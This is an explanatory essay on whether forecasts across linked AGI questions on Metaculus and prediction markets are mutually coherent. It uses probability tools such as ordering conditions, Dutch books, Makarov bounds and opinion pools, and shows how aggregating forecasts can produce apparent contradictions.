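# Coherence among linked AGI questions on forecasting platforms and prediction markets

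## The linked questions and what it means for their answers to agree

Forecasting platforms and prediction markets are websites where people estimate the probability of future events. Many of their questions concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can do all the intellectual work people do, and superintelligence, a system at least as good as the best people at everything. Users forecast when such systems will arrive, how far apart the milestones will be, and what will happen to the economy afterwards. Because these questions are all about the same future, the answer to one limits the possible answers to the others.

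Metaculus's forecasts seem hard to reconcile with the limits. In a copy of its question list dated 26 October 2026 (a search listing dates the same text to 26 July), the median date was 3 September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI system and 8 November 2030 for the first "general" one. A separate question, on the time from weak AGI to the first superintelligent AI, had a median of 28.1 months. Adding 28.1 months to the median date for weak AGI puts superintelligence in early January 2030, ten months before the median date for the first general system.

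The forum post *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* raised the same puzzle using older figures. The medians for weak and general AI were about 57 months apart, but the forecast on the gap question was only 25.82 months. The post's author thought the gap question ended at general AI. It actually ends at superintelligence, which should take longer, so the mismatch was, if anything, worse than the post suggested.

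### The platforms and how to read their numbers

Metaculus has no trading. Users submit probabilities and earn scores for accuracy once the answer is known, and the site displays a community prediction that combines their forecasts. For a question about a date, each forecaster spreads probability over a range of dates. The cumulative probability for a given date is the chance that the event has happened by then. The median is the date at which this chance reaches 50%, and the lower and upper quartiles are the dates at which it reaches 25% and 75%. For weak AGI, the 2026 copy had a median in 2027 and quartiles of 23 September 2026 and 1 November 2029, so the crowd gave a one-in-four chance that weak AGI would come after October 2029.

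The crowds also differ in size. About 1,800 people had forecast weak AGI and about 1,900 general AI, against 357 for the gap.

On Manifold, users trade with play money called mana (Ṁ). Kalshi and Polymarket use real money, and Polymarket runs on cryptocurrency. On all three, a typical market sells a share that pays one unit if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the event is 30% likely expects the share to pay 0.30 on average, and so expects to profit by buying below that price or selling above it. When enough people trade this way, the price settles near a figure one can read as the market's probability.

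That reading needs some care. *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) describes a Polymarket price that implied a 6% chance of Donald Trump being president again by 31 March 2021. It concludes that the price was probably wrong, but reports trouble getting money into the market to bet against it. Prices in thin markets are even less reliable. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* stood at 76% in April 2026 with less than Ṁ200 in play, so one trader with a firm opinion could have set the price.

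Some markets come in date ladders, sets of yes/no questions on whether the same event will happen before successive years. Each question's probability is a point on a cumulative distribution. *Forecasting AGI*, a comparison from early 2025, treats a Manifold ladder as such a distribution, with 14% for AGI before 2026, 47% before 2028 and 57% before 2029. Subtracting the first figure from the last gives a 43% probability that AGI arrives between 2026 and the end of 2028.

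Platforms also summarise their distributions differently. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* mirrors the Metaculus general AI question, and an undated copy of it shows an "expected" year of 2036.38. An expected year is a mean, which a small chance of very late arrival can make much later while barely changing the median. The six-year gap between Manifold's 2036 and Metaculus's 2030 is between a mean and a median, so it doesn't directly measure how much the two forecasts disagree.

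Forecasts from different months can also disagree simply because people changed their minds in between. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, captured on 15 March 2026, gives an estimate of September 2032 for general AI, nearly two years later than the figure in the puzzle above.

### What each question requires

The weak AGI question dates from January 2020. In the text that Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces, a single system has to pass four tests, all of which a typical college-educated person should find easy:

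- converse well enough to win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for a chatbot that judges cannot tell from a person;
- score 90% or more on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of sentences in which only common sense settles what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of an SAT, the American college-entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
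- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen alone and explore all 24 rooms, with the equivalent of under 100 hours of play.

The system must also be "unified", which rules out a bundle of specialist programs combined just for the test. It should be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam problem or report its progress while it plays a game.

The date that counts is the day the public first gets a description of the system and its capabilities, even if the judgement that it qualifies comes later. A forecaster can therefore still put probability on a past date, such as the lower quartile of 23 September 2026, because a qualifying system may already be public but not yet tested on the Atari game.

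The general AI question has the same structure and also requires one unified system to pass every test, but the tests are harder. The system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which participants can exchange text, images and audio and the judges are told to unmask the machine. It must have the robotic skill to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people. It must average at least 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that spans many academic and professional subjects. It must also solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in the APPS benchmark, with one attempt at each.

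Metaculus has changed this text at least once. The wording on Manifold requires 75% accuracy in every MMLU subject as well as a 90% average, while Longterm Wiki's capture from March 2026 has only the 90% average. A system that averaged 92% but managed 60% in one subject would pass under the newer wording but not under the older one on Manifold. Manifold's market resolves by the Metaculus criteria, so presumably the newer text governs it, but a trader who reads only Manifold's page is pricing a slightly harder event. The effect is probably small, but it shows that questions with identical titles can have different criteria.

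The gap question, *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021), ends at a much more demanding milestone. Grilo, in the discussion under *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?* (2025), quotes the definition: a superintelligent AI can perform "any task humans can perform in 2021" at least as well as the best humans in each domain. The examples include professional sport, cookery, psychotherapy and Nobel-level science. The AI may do these things itself or design sub-agents that do them, so one robot could play football and another perform brain surgery. For any given task, the system must either have the ability already or be able to acquire it in less than seven days, with ordinary access to the internet and computing resources.

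An older Metaculus question, *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2020), has the same starting point but measures the time until a superintelligent oracle, the AI literature's term for a system that only answers questions. In October 2025, the oracle question had a median of 22.4 months, and the gap question had a median of 32.6 months in the same copy.

### Which milestones have to come in order

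If milestone B cannot occur before milestone A, then the probability of B by any date cannot exceed the probability of A by that date. This ordering condition holds because every future in which B has happened is also one in which A has. It applies to these questions only if their wording forces that order.

Meeting Metaculus's definition of superintelligence nearly implies meeting its definition of general AI. Metaculus describes all the general AI tests as completable by at least some humans, and a superintelligent AI must match the best humans at anything humans could do in 2021. A superintelligence could therefore pass the Turing test and the exam, build the car, and do the programming.

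The argument still has gaps. A superintelligence may delegate to sub-agents, but the general AI system has to be unified, so a system that delegates the model car to a purpose-built robot might satisfy only the first definition. The general AI question also depends on a public announcement, whereas the title of the gap question refers only to creation, so a company could in principle build a superintelligence and keep it secret for a year. The seven-day learning allowance means a system could also count as superintelligent before it can assemble the car, but a week is much shorter than the ten months in the puzzle.

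The wording of the questions doesn't guarantee that weak AI will come before general AI, though most forecasters surely expect it to and are probably right. The weak test requires a system to play an Atari game, but the general tests don't, and a developer whose system builds model cars may see no reason to make it play one. Under the weak test's clause on training data, a system that has read dozens of SAT exams on the internet fails however good its mathematics, but it could still pass the general test. Not every quotation of the weak AI question includes that clause, so it may no longer apply.

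Researchers often rank definitions of advanced AI by difficulty. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* rates the criteria for advanced AI used in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a forecasting contest, as stronger than Metaculus's criteria for weak AGI. Such rankings help in guessing which event will come later, but they yield an ordering condition only where the stronger criteria include all the weaker ones.

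The gap question assumes that weak AGI will come before superintelligence. In Metaculus' July 2025 figures, the question's scale starts at 0.033 months, or about one day, and 1.2% of the probability is below that. Someone who thought superintelligence might come first, because of the Atari game for instance, could only put that probability in the same bin as "within a day".

The starting point of the gap question, the arrival of weak AGI, may also be hard to date. Grilo had offered a bet of $10,000, adjusted for inflation, on whether the question would resolve unambiguously by the end of 2028. In January 2026 a commenter called fergusq replied that superintelligence could arrive without the question resolving, because the definition of weak AGI is too ambiguous to determine when it arrived. Grilo answered that no money would change hands in that case. This settles the bet but leaves a problem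 for anyone combining the forecasts, because a forecaster who takes the ambiguity seriously will answer the gap question only for futures in which Metaculus can date both weak AGI and superintelligence.

The oracle, in the ordinary sense of the word, should come no later than full superintelligence, because a system that matches the best humans at every task can also answer questions as well as they can. The exception is if the forecasting question requires answers beyond any human's. The oracle and general AI could come in either order. An oracle doesn't need robotics, which *Forecasting AGI* identifies as the part of the general AI question most likely to cause delay. Forecasts of a superintelligent oracle in 2029 and a general AI system in 2031 would therefore be consistent.

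### Coherence

A set of probabilities is coherent if a single joint probability distribution could produce them all. A joint distribution assigns a probability to each possible combination of milestone dates, and each individual forecast can be calculated from it.

On two other questions in the 2026 copy, Metaculus had 87% for the first AGI coming from a research group that is part of a for-profit corporation, and 11% for one that is part of a government project. If those outcomes are mutually exclusive, their probabilities should add up to no more than 100%. They add up to 98%, which is coherent and leaves 2% for universities, charities and other groups. Had the government figure been 20%, the total would have been 107%, which is incoherent unless a company could build AGI as part of a government project. In that case the outcomes would overlap, and a total above 100% would not show incoherence.

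The same list includes a pair of nested events. Forecasters gave a 0.5% chance that mind uploading (transferring a human mind to a computer) would happen before AGI, and a 4.5% chance that it would happen no later than five years after AGI. If AGI arrives, the first event implies the second, so the second probability should be at least as high, as it is here.

For the opening puzzle, let W, G and S be the dates of weak AGI, general AI and superintelligence, and let D be the gap, so that S = W + D. The forecasts describe W, G and D separately. Suppose the loopholes never matter, so that S cannot come before G. The medians are then coherent if there is a joint distribution in which W has a median of 3 September 2027, D of 28.1 months and G of 8 November 2030, with G never later than S. Three equally likely futures, invented for the purpose, are enough:

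| Future | Weak AGI (W) | Gap (D) | Superintelligence (S) | General AI (G) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | December 2026 | 8 months | August 2027 | May 2027 |
| Stalled | 3 September 2027 | 120 months | September 2037 | January 2036 |
| Late | November 2029 | 28.1 months | March 2032 | 8 November 2030 |

The middle value in each of the three forecast columns is the Metaculus median, and general AI precedes superintelligence in every row. The median date for superintelligence is March 2032, more than two years later than the January 2030 date found by simple addition. Simple addition gave the wrong date because the median of a sum need not equal the sum of the medians. A reply to *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* made this point and added that it holds even if the same people answer all three questions and each of them is consistent. So the three medians on their own do not contradict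 one another.

The medians could still be wrong or strange. The table shows only that at least one way for the future to go fits them. It gives no reason to believe in those particular futures, and its three rows cannot also satisfy the constraints that the quartiles add. Even implausible forecasts can be coherent. Somebody who is certain that weak AGI will arrive next Tuesday and superintelligence in exactly 400 years is coherent, and so is somebody who expects superintelligence to leave economic growth unchanged. People can use evidence to argue about whether such forecasts are plausible, but no evidence about AI could make all the numbers in a strict conflict right. For example, if a date ladder had AGI at 57% before 2029 and 50% before 2030, on the same definition, at least one of those prices would have to be wrong.

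Loopholes in the wording blur this line, but we can measure by how much. Suppose a forecaster gives superintelligence a 60% chance by the end of 2030 and general AI a 50% chance by the same date. If superintelligence cannot come first, these probabilities contradict each other. If it can, through an unannounced system or one that delegates to sub-agents, they are coherent only if the forecaster sees at least a 10% chance that superintelligence will exist by the end of 2030 while no system yet qualifies for the general AI question. In general, when the later milestone gets a higher probability than the earlier one, the difference is the minimum probability the forecaster must give to the order being reversed. One percentage point might be a reasonable allowance for odd wording, but ten would be hard to defend, and probably few people who give such a pair of numbers have the loophole in mind.

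## Tests that show whether date forecasts can all be right

### Comparing two milestones at every date

Comparing two medians checks the ordering condition at a single point, but the condition has to hold at every date. If superintelligence cannot come before general AI, its cumulative probability can never be the higher of the two. These invented forecasts pass at the median and fail later on:

| Milestone | 25% by the end of | 50% by the end of | 75% by the end of |
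|---|---|---|---|
| General AI | 2028 | 2031 | 2042 |
| Superintelligence | 2030 | 2034 | 2039 |

In one forecast, superintelligence has a 75% chance of arriving by the end of 2039. In the other, general AI does not reach 75% until 2042. The two contradict each other because together they make superintelligence more likely than general AI by the end of 2039. Someone could easily make this mistake by being very unsure about when general AI will arrive, then forecasting superintelligence on another day with a narrower range of dates in mind.

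Equivalently, each percentile of the earlier milestone must fall no later than the same percentile of the later one. For example, if superintelligence reaches a 75% chance of having arrived on some date, the ordering condition requires general AI to have at least a 75% chance by then, so general AI's 75th percentile must fall on or before that date. The same reasoning works for any other percentage, and it also works in reverse, from percentiles back to cumulative probabilities. The percentile version suits Metaculus's medians and quartiles, and the cumulative version suits date ladders.

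Some forecasters think AGI may never arrive, so their cumulative probability levels off below 100%. The ordering condition applies to that level too, so superintelligence can't be more likely to arrive eventually than general AI is. In the percentile version, a percentile that the forecast never reaches counts as infinitely late.

If two complete forecasts pass at every date, they are coherent, because a simple method can build a joint distribution that produces both. Each simulated future uses one random number between 0 and 100, and each milestone arrives at that percentile of its own forecast. If the number is 30, general AI arrives at its 30th percentile and superintelligence at its own 30th percentile, which is no earlier. Over many draws, each milestone's arrival dates match its forecast, and superintelligence never comes before general AI. The method also works for a chain of three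 or more milestones. It may fail if people separately forecast the gap between two milestones, because the method already determines the gap in every future, and the resulting gaps may not match that forecast.

### Answers that have to add up

When a list of outcomes covers every possibility and no two can happen together, the probabilities must add up to 100%. People forecasting dates tend to forget the outcome "never". If a forecaster gives 25% to AGI by the end of 2027, 35% to 2028–2030 and 40% to 2031 or later, then gives 5% to "never" on a separate question, the total is 105%, unless the 40% was meant to include "never".

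Few people's answers add up perfectly, so a practical test needs some tolerance. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025) treats a forecaster's probabilities as prices and calculates the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against them. In a simulated market with a $1 subsidy, a set of answers fails if it would guarantee the trader a cent or more. Giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite is roughly at that limit.

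The tolerance is much stricter near 0% and 100%. Giving 89% to an event and 1% to its opposite also misses 100% by ten points, but their formula puts the guaranteed profit at nearly six cents. This seems right, because someone who is 89% sure of an event should give its opposite 11%, which is very different from 1%. Many of the interesting AGI questions are about early dates with low probabilities, where a flat allowance of ten points would accept almost any forecasts.

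### Conditional questions

A conditional question asks for the probability of one event given another. Suppose forecasters give general AI a 40% chance by the end of 2030. If it arrives by then, they give superintelligence an 80% chance by the end of 2035, and if it doesn't, 20%. The law of total probability fixes what they must say about superintelligence by 2035 when no condition applies:

(40% × 80%) + (60% × 20%) = 44%

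An unconditional forecast of 60% would be incoherent with the other three. A quicker check doesn't need the 40%. The unconditional probability is a weighted average of the two conditional ones, so it must lie between 20% and 80%.

Platforms often have only one of the two conditional questions. Without the 20% forecast, the unconditional probability could be anywhere from 32%, if superintelligence has no chance of arriving by 2035 without general AI by 2030, to 92%, if it is certain to arrive anyway. That range is so wide that the test would catch few inconsistent forecasts.

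One conditional question is enough to check two forecasts against each other when the second event implies the first. Superintelligence by 2030 implies general AI by 2030, if we ignore loopholes in the wording, so the probability of superintelligence without general AI is zero. If general AI has a 40% chance of arriving by 2030, and superintelligence has a 25% chance of arriving by then given that general AI does, superintelligence by 2030 must have a 10% chance.

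### The Dutch book argument

These rules come from probability theory. The best-known argument that a forecaster's opinions should obey them goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. In a 1937 paper, which appears in English as *Foresight* (1992), de Finetti treated a person's probability for an event as the price at which they would buy or sell a bet that pays $1 if the event happens, like a share in a prediction market. A Dutch book is a set of bets at the person's own prices that makes them lose money whatever happens.

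The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's supplement on Bayesian epistemology gives the smallest example, in which someone assigns a 51% chance to a statement and a 51% chance to its opposite. This person would pay $1.02 for two tickets that together return exactly $1.

The ordering condition works in the same way. Take the forecaster who gives superintelligence a 60% chance by the end of 2030 and general AI a 50% chance. A bookmaker sells this forecaster a superintelligence ticket for 60 cents and buys a general AI ticket from them for 50 cents. Both trades look fair to the forecaster, who ends up with the following:

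| By the end of 2030 | Superintelligence ticket (bought) | General AI ticket (sold) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither exists | −$0.60 | +$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| General AI only | −$0.60 | −$0.50 | −$1.10 |
| Both exist | +$0.40 | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |

The forecaster loses at least ten cents in every row. The table has no row for superintelligence without general AI, because the ordering condition assumes this can't happen. If one of the loopholes in the wording allowed it, the forecaster would gain 90 cents in that case, so the loss would no longer be certain.

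The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the general result that whenever someone's betting prices break the axioms of probability, some set of bets at those prices, called a Dutch book, guarantees one side a loss. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955, which is roughly that no finite set of bets can guarantee a loss if the prices obey the axioms. De Finetti called degrees of belief "coherent" when nobody can make a Dutch book against them. For a finite list of yes/no questions, the probabilities are coherent exactly when some joint distribution could produce them all.

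The argument doesn't show that incoherent forecasters will lose money. They can refuse to bet, and on Metaculus there is nobody to bet with. The philosopher Alan Hájek also points out that reversing the bets can guarantee the forecaster a profit. Here, if the bookmaker buys the superintelligence ticket and sells the general AI one, the forecaster is certain to gain at least ten cents. Hájek calls this a "Czech book", and taken at face value it is as good an argument for being incoherent as the Dutch book is for being coherent.

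I think the more convincing reading is the one the encyclopedia attributes to Ramsey and de Finetti themselves, that incoherence is a kind of inconsistency. Even if nobody bets, our forecaster is mistaken to value the superintelligence ticket at 60 cents and the general AI ticket at 50, because the general AI ticket pays out whenever the superintelligence ticket does.

The mistake may still be understandable. The encyclopedia discusses people who could reasonably be less than certain of a logical truth because they don't know it is one. A forecaster who hasn't noticed that the definition of superintelligence more or less includes the tests for general AI is in a similar position, and can correct the mistake by reading the two questions side by side.

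### Why medians don't subtract

All the tests so far use probabilities. Adding medians gave the wrong date in the opening puzzle, and subtracting medians is no better for testing a forecast of the gap.

Suppose someone thinks three worlds are equally likely. Each year in the table means 1 January of that year, and superintelligence always comes six months after general AI.

| World | Weak AGI | General AI | Superintelligence | Weak AGI to general AI | Weak AGI to superintelligence |
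|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2026 | 2027 | mid-2027 | 1 year | 1.5 years |
| Long gap | 2027 | 2033 | mid-2033 | 6 years | 6.5 years |
| Late | 2033 | 2034 | mid-2034 | 1 year | 1.5 years |
| **Median** | **2027** | **2033** | **mid-2033** | **1 year** | **1.5 years** |

The median dates for weak AGI and general AI are six years apart, but the median gap is one year. Both median dates come from the long-gap world, which has the middle date for each event. Subtracting one from the other therefore gives that world's six-year gap, while in the other two worlds general AI follows weak AGI after one year.

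Adding medians goes wrong for the same reason. The median date for weak AGI plus the median gap between weak AGI and superintelligence gives mid-2028. That is four and a half years before the median date for general AI, even though superintelligence comes last in every world. The sum combines the weak AGI date from one world with the gap from the other two.

The median date for superintelligence equals the median date for weak AGI plus the median gap between them if the gap is the same length in every scenario, or if a later arrival of weak AGI always comes with a gap that is at least as long. Adding medians is therefore about right for forecasters who think that slow progress to weak AGI would mean AI research is hard and the next step will be slow too. The sum could be off by years for forecasters who expect a late arrival to be followed by a short gap, for example because developers would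 have far more computing power by then.

### What two date forecasts do imply about the gap

The mean gap between two dates equals the difference between their means, however the dates depend on each other, which is not always true of medians. In the example, the mean date is September 2028 for weak AGI and May 2031 for general AI. These are two years and eight months apart, which is also the average of the three gaps of one, six and one years.

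In the discussion under *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?*, one reader asked whether to take the site's timelines as averages or medians. This test depends on the answer. The headline figures are medians, and they are hard to convert to means because means depend heavily on very late arrivals. Moving a 1% chance of general AI from 2036 to 7026 adds about 50 years to the mean. If there is a 1% chance that it never arrives, there is no finite mean.

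One way around this is to pick a cutoff and count every later arrival, including "never", as happening at the cutoff. Both means then always exist, and the difference between them is the average time before the cutoff when weak AGI exists but general AI doesn't. With a cutoff of 2030, the gaps in the three worlds are one year, three years and zero. They average 16 months, which is also the difference between the two capped means. The test uses only the forecasts up to the cutoff and ignores the far future, where forecasts are least reliable.

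Two date forecasts also limit how likely a short gap between the dates can be. Statisticians call these limits the Makarov bounds. According to *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables* (Zhang and Richardson, 2024), Andrey Kolmogorov posed the problem, and G. D. Makarov and Ludger Rüschendorf solved it independently in 1982.

The same problem comes up in medicine. A clinical trial shows how one group of patients does with a treatment and how another does without it, but nobody can observe the same patient both ways. *High confidence inference on the probability an individual benefits from treatment* (2022) uses the Makarov bounds in that setting. Forecasting platforms similarly give one distribution for each milestone but no information about how the milestone dates are related.

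Let Y be the date of the earlier milestone, X the date of the later one, and F_Y and F_X their cumulative probabilities. For any length of time z and any date x:

1. If Y ≤ x − z and X > x, then X − Y > z.
2. So P(X − Y > z) ≥ P(Y ≤ x − z and X > x) ≥ F_Y(x − z) − F_X(x).
3. Therefore P(X − Y ≤ z) ≤ 1 − [F_Y(x − z) − F_X(x)].

The first line holds because if one milestone arrives at least z before some date and the other arrives strictly after that date, they are more than z apart. To get the second line, we start with all the futures in which Y arrives by x − z and remove those in which X has also arrived by x, which have a total probability of at most F_X(x).

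For example, suppose weak AGI has an 80% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and general AI only a 20% chance by the end of 2030. The probability of a gap of three years or less is then at most 1 − (0.8 − 0.2), or 40%. The median gap must therefore be longer than three years, so a forecaster who put it at 28 months would be incoherent, however they thought the two dates were related. The bound holds for every x, so the best test uses the date that makes the difference in the square brackets largest. If the difference is never positive, the bound is 100% or more and rules nothing out.

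The bound also applies to the gap between weak AGI and superintelligence. If superintelligence can't come before general AI, that gap is at least as long as the one between weak AGI and general AI, so it is no more likely to be short. Metaculus's forecast for general AI can therefore limit its forecast for the time from weak AGI to superintelligence.

In the three-world example, take x as 2032 and z as five years. Weak AGI has a two-thirds chance by 2027 and general AI a one-third chance by 2032, so the chance of a gap of five years or less is at most two-thirds. Trying other dates gives the same limit for any gap length of at least one year but less than six. The two date forecasts alone therefore imply at least a one-in-three chance of a gap of six years or more. The median gap can be as short as a year, as it is here, but the 75th percentile must be at least six years.

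The matching lower bound is P(X − Y ≤ z) ≥ F_X(x) − P(Y < x − z). An older version, from Williamson and Downs in 1990, replaces P(Y < x − z) with F_Y(x − z), which also counts the chance that Y falls exactly on x − z. The two are equal for a smooth forecast, but Zhang and Richardson show that the older version is weaker than it needs to be when probability is concentrated on particular dates, as it is when people forecast by calendar year. In the three-world example, the older version gives a lower bound of zero for a gap of one year or less. The corrected version gives one-third, because weak AGI never arrives before 2026, so the gap can't be more than a year if general AI arrives in 2027.

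Makarov originally stated his result for quantiles, which include medians and quartiles. *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk in Marginal Problems via Optimal Transport* (2023) explains that the two versions are equivalent and extends the bounds to cases where the original distributions may be slightly wrong. This case is probably more realistic for AGI forecasts, because a platform's aggregate is only an estimate of what its users believe.

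The upper bound cannot be tightened, because for any given gap length some joint distribution reaches it exactly. But different lengths may need different joint distributions, so a gap forecast can respect the bounds at every length and still be incoherent with the two date forecasts. Suppose someone accepts the date forecasts in the three-world example but gives the gap a two-thirds chance of being one year and a one-third chance of being seven years. That gap forecast satisfies both Makarov bounds at every length. But its mean is three years, and the date forecasts require a mean of two years and eight months, so no joint distribution can produce all three forecasts.

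## How combining forecasts creates apparent contradictions

The tests so far treat a set of forecasts as one person's opinions. But a forecasting platform combines forecasts from hundreds of people, which can produce a contradiction that none of them believes.

### How Metaculus forms the community prediction

In its FAQ, Metaculus sets out the calculation:

1. Keep only each forecaster's latest forecast. Forecasts that people have withdrawn don't count and, by default, neither do forecasts from bots.
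2. Rank the remaining forecasts from oldest (1) to newest (N).
3. Give the forecast with rank n a weight proportional to e^√n.
4. Combine the weighted forecasts.

As a rule of thumb, Metaculus says that on a question with N forecasters, about √N people have to forecast or update before the community prediction changes much. For 1,800 forecasters, that is about 42 people. Its weighting formula gives half the total weight to the newest 60 or so of 1,800 forecasts, and about nine-tenths to the newest 190. With 357 forecasts, the newest 25 or so carry half the weight. The number of forecasters shown beside an AGI question is therefore much larger than the number of people determining the answer at any moment.

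The weights depend on how forecasts rank by recency, not on their age, so the newest forecast on a question gets the largest weight even if it is a year old.

The last step depends on the type of question. For a yes/no question, Metaculus takes the weighted median of the probabilities. For a multiple-choice question, it takes the median for each option and then rescales the medians to add up to 100% ("normalised medians"). For a numeric question, it averages the forecasters' distributions by taking the weighted average of their cumulative probabilities at each value. Metaculus described these methods in its analysis of a 2026 tournament for forecasting bots, and Wilson and Bash, who work there, described the same methods in 2025.

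Neither account mentions date questions, but Metaculus groups them with numeric questions as "range questions" and gives both the same interface, so it presumably combines their forecasts in the same way. If so, the headline date for weak AGI is the median of an averaged distribution, not the median of 1,800 people's median dates. The FAQ's introduction could suggest the latter because it describes the community prediction simply as a median.

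### When the same people answer every question

Suppose the same people answer two questions, and each person has the same weight on both. Suppose also that everyone gives superintelligence by 2030 a probability no higher than they give general AI by 2030. The community's forecasts will then satisfy the ordering condition too, whichever way Metaculus combines the individual forecasts.

An average multiplies each person's two probabilities by that person's weight and adds up the results for each question. No term in the superintelligence sum is larger than the matching term in the general AI sum, so the superintelligence total can't be larger either.

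For medians, let m be the median probability for general AI. People with at least half the weight gave general AI a probability of m or less. They gave superintelligence no more than that, so at least half the weight on the superintelligence question is also at m or below, and its median can't be higher than m. (If the median falls midway between two forecasts, the argument works for each of the two.)

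Averaging with fixed weights preserves coherence in general, not just order. A coherent forecaster's answers all come from a single joint distribution. Averaging these distributions across forecasters produces another joint distribution, and the forecast it gives for each question, including questions about the gap between two dates, is the average of the individual forecasts. If the same coherent forecasters, with the same weights, had answered the weak AGI, general AI and gap questions, the three averaged forecasts would also be coherent.

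Statisticians call a rule for combining probabilities an opinion pool, and a weighted average is a linear opinion pool. Kevin McConway's *Marginalization and Linear Opinion Pools* (1981) considers rules that give the same result whether we combine people's full distributions and then read off the answer to one question, or read off each person's answer and combine those. It shows that only weighted averages do this when there are at least three possible outcomes and the pool gives zero probability to any event that everybody gives zero.

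*Combining Probability Distributions* (1986), by Christian Genest and James Zidek, compares the linear pool with its alternatives. The best known, the logarithmic pool, takes a weighted geometric mean of the probabilities and rescales it. If new evidence arrives and everyone agrees on how strongly it favours each outcome, the logarithmic pool gives the same answer whether people update before or after pooling; the linear pool generally doesn't. But the logarithmic pool fails McConway's condition, so a platform that used it separately on each question could display incoherent forecasts even if the same crowd answered every question.

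Medians fail McConway's condition too. Three people might forecast who will build the first AGI as follows:

| | Company | Government | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Second forecaster | 20% | 70% | 10% |
| Third forecaster | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| **Median** | **20%** | **20%** | **10%** |
| **Normalised median** | **40%** | **40%** | **20%** |

Each forecaster's answers add up to 100%, but the medians add up to 50%. With only two outcomes this can't happen, because the median probability of "no" is always 100% minus the median probability of "yes".

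A Metaculus question group puts several related questions on one page and combines the forecasts for each question separately. Metaculus warns that the resulting probabilities needn't add up to 100%, even when only one of the outcomes can occur. When Metaculus introduced multiple-choice questions, in which the probabilities always add up to 100%, it gave logical coherence as a reason to use them for mutually exclusive outcomes. It also added an "Auto-sum" button for individual forecasters, which spreads any missing probability proportionally across the options.

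Rescaling can create a different mismatch. If Metaculus asked the three people in the table a yes/no question about whether a company will build the first AGI, it would display 20%, while the multiple-choice version would display 40%. Nobody has changed their mind, but a reader who found both pages might reasonably think the crowd had contradicted itself.

The same thing can happen between yes/no questions and date questions. Suppose three people give general AI by 2030 probabilities of 10%, 15% and 65%, and each gives superintelligence by 2030 five points less. A yes/no question on general AI would show the median, 15%. A date question on superintelligence would show a cumulative probability by 2030 of 25%, the average of 5%, 10% and 60%. The site would show superintelligence ten points ahead, even though all three people think general AI is more likely. So it's worth checking how widely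 the individual forecasts are spread before treating a yes/no forecast and a point on a date forecast as contradictory. If they are tightly grouped, the median and the average will be close.

Averaging forecasts doesn't preserve independence either. An optimist and a pessimist might both think that the date of weak AGI is independent of how long superintelligence will take afterwards. The optimist gives a 90% chance to weak AGI by the end of 2028 and a 90% chance to a gap of less than two years, and so an 81% chance to both. The pessimist gives each a 10% chance, and so a 1% chance to both. Their forecasts average 50% for each event and 41% for both, but independence would require 25% for both.

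In the combined forecast, early arrival and a short gap go together because the same person expects both. Simulating superintelligence dates by drawing a weak AGI date from one community prediction and an independent gap from another leaves out this link. The simulation would be wrong for this crowd, even though the same method would be right for each member's own forecast.

Conditional questions have a similar problem. Suppose the optimist gives general AI a 90% chance, and superintelligence a 90% chance if general AI arrives, while the pessimist gives 10% for both. If superintelligence requires general AI, their unconditional probabilities for it are again 81% and 1%, which average 41%. But their forecasts on the other two questions each average 50%, which implies a 25% chance of superintelligence. The combined conditional forecast would have to be 82% to match the unconditional average.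 Weighting each person's conditional forecast by the probability they give the condition produces that 82%, but a platform that combines each question separately doesn't apply those weights.

### When different people answer

In practice people choose which questions to answer. In this example each person is coherent and everybody has equal weight, but only one of them forecasts superintelligence on the site:

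| By the end of 2032 | General AI | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 60% |
| Ben | 30% | 15%, not submitted |
| Chloe | 25% | 10%, not submitted |
| **Displayed average** | **45%** | **60%** |

If Ben and Chloe had answered the superintelligence question, the average would be about 28%. The displayed 60% is 15 points above the figure for general AI because they expect slower progress and didn't answer.

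The real AGI questions have different crowds. About 1,800 people have forecast weak AGI, about 1,900 have forecast general AI, and 357 have forecast the gap. The Metaculus question list doesn't show who answered each one, so the first two crowds could share anywhere from no forecasters to all 1,800. Even if all 357 people who forecast the gap also forecast general AI, more than 80% of the general AI forecasters have never forecast the gap.

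A small difference in opinion between the groups would then be enough to break the ordering condition. Metaculus has general AI at 50% by 8 November 2030. Suppose, for illustration, that the gap question's forecasters think superintelligence has a 60% chance by that date. If they are coherent, they must give general AI at least 60% too. If all of them also answered the general AI question, with equal weights, they make up 19% of that crowd, and everyone else needs to average just under 48% to produce the displayed 50%. A difference of about 12 points between the two groups could therefore explain a ten-point violation. People who seek out a question about superintelligence may well expect faster AI progress than other users do, so a 12-point difference would be plausible, but that is a guess.

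*Metaculus and medians* gives an example from outside AI, a pair of questions about the 2022 monkeypox outbreak. The question on infections had 203 forecasters and a community prediction of about 248,000, while the question on deaths had 77 forecasters and a community prediction of 541. Dividing deaths by infections gives a fatality rate of about 0.2%. But at least 126 of the people who forecast infections did not forecast deaths, so the 0.2% may not be any forecaster's estimate. According to the post, displaying the median of the combined distribution made the headline figures several times too low. This makes the ratio unreliable too, for much the same reason that subtracting one median date from another doesn't reliably give the median gap.

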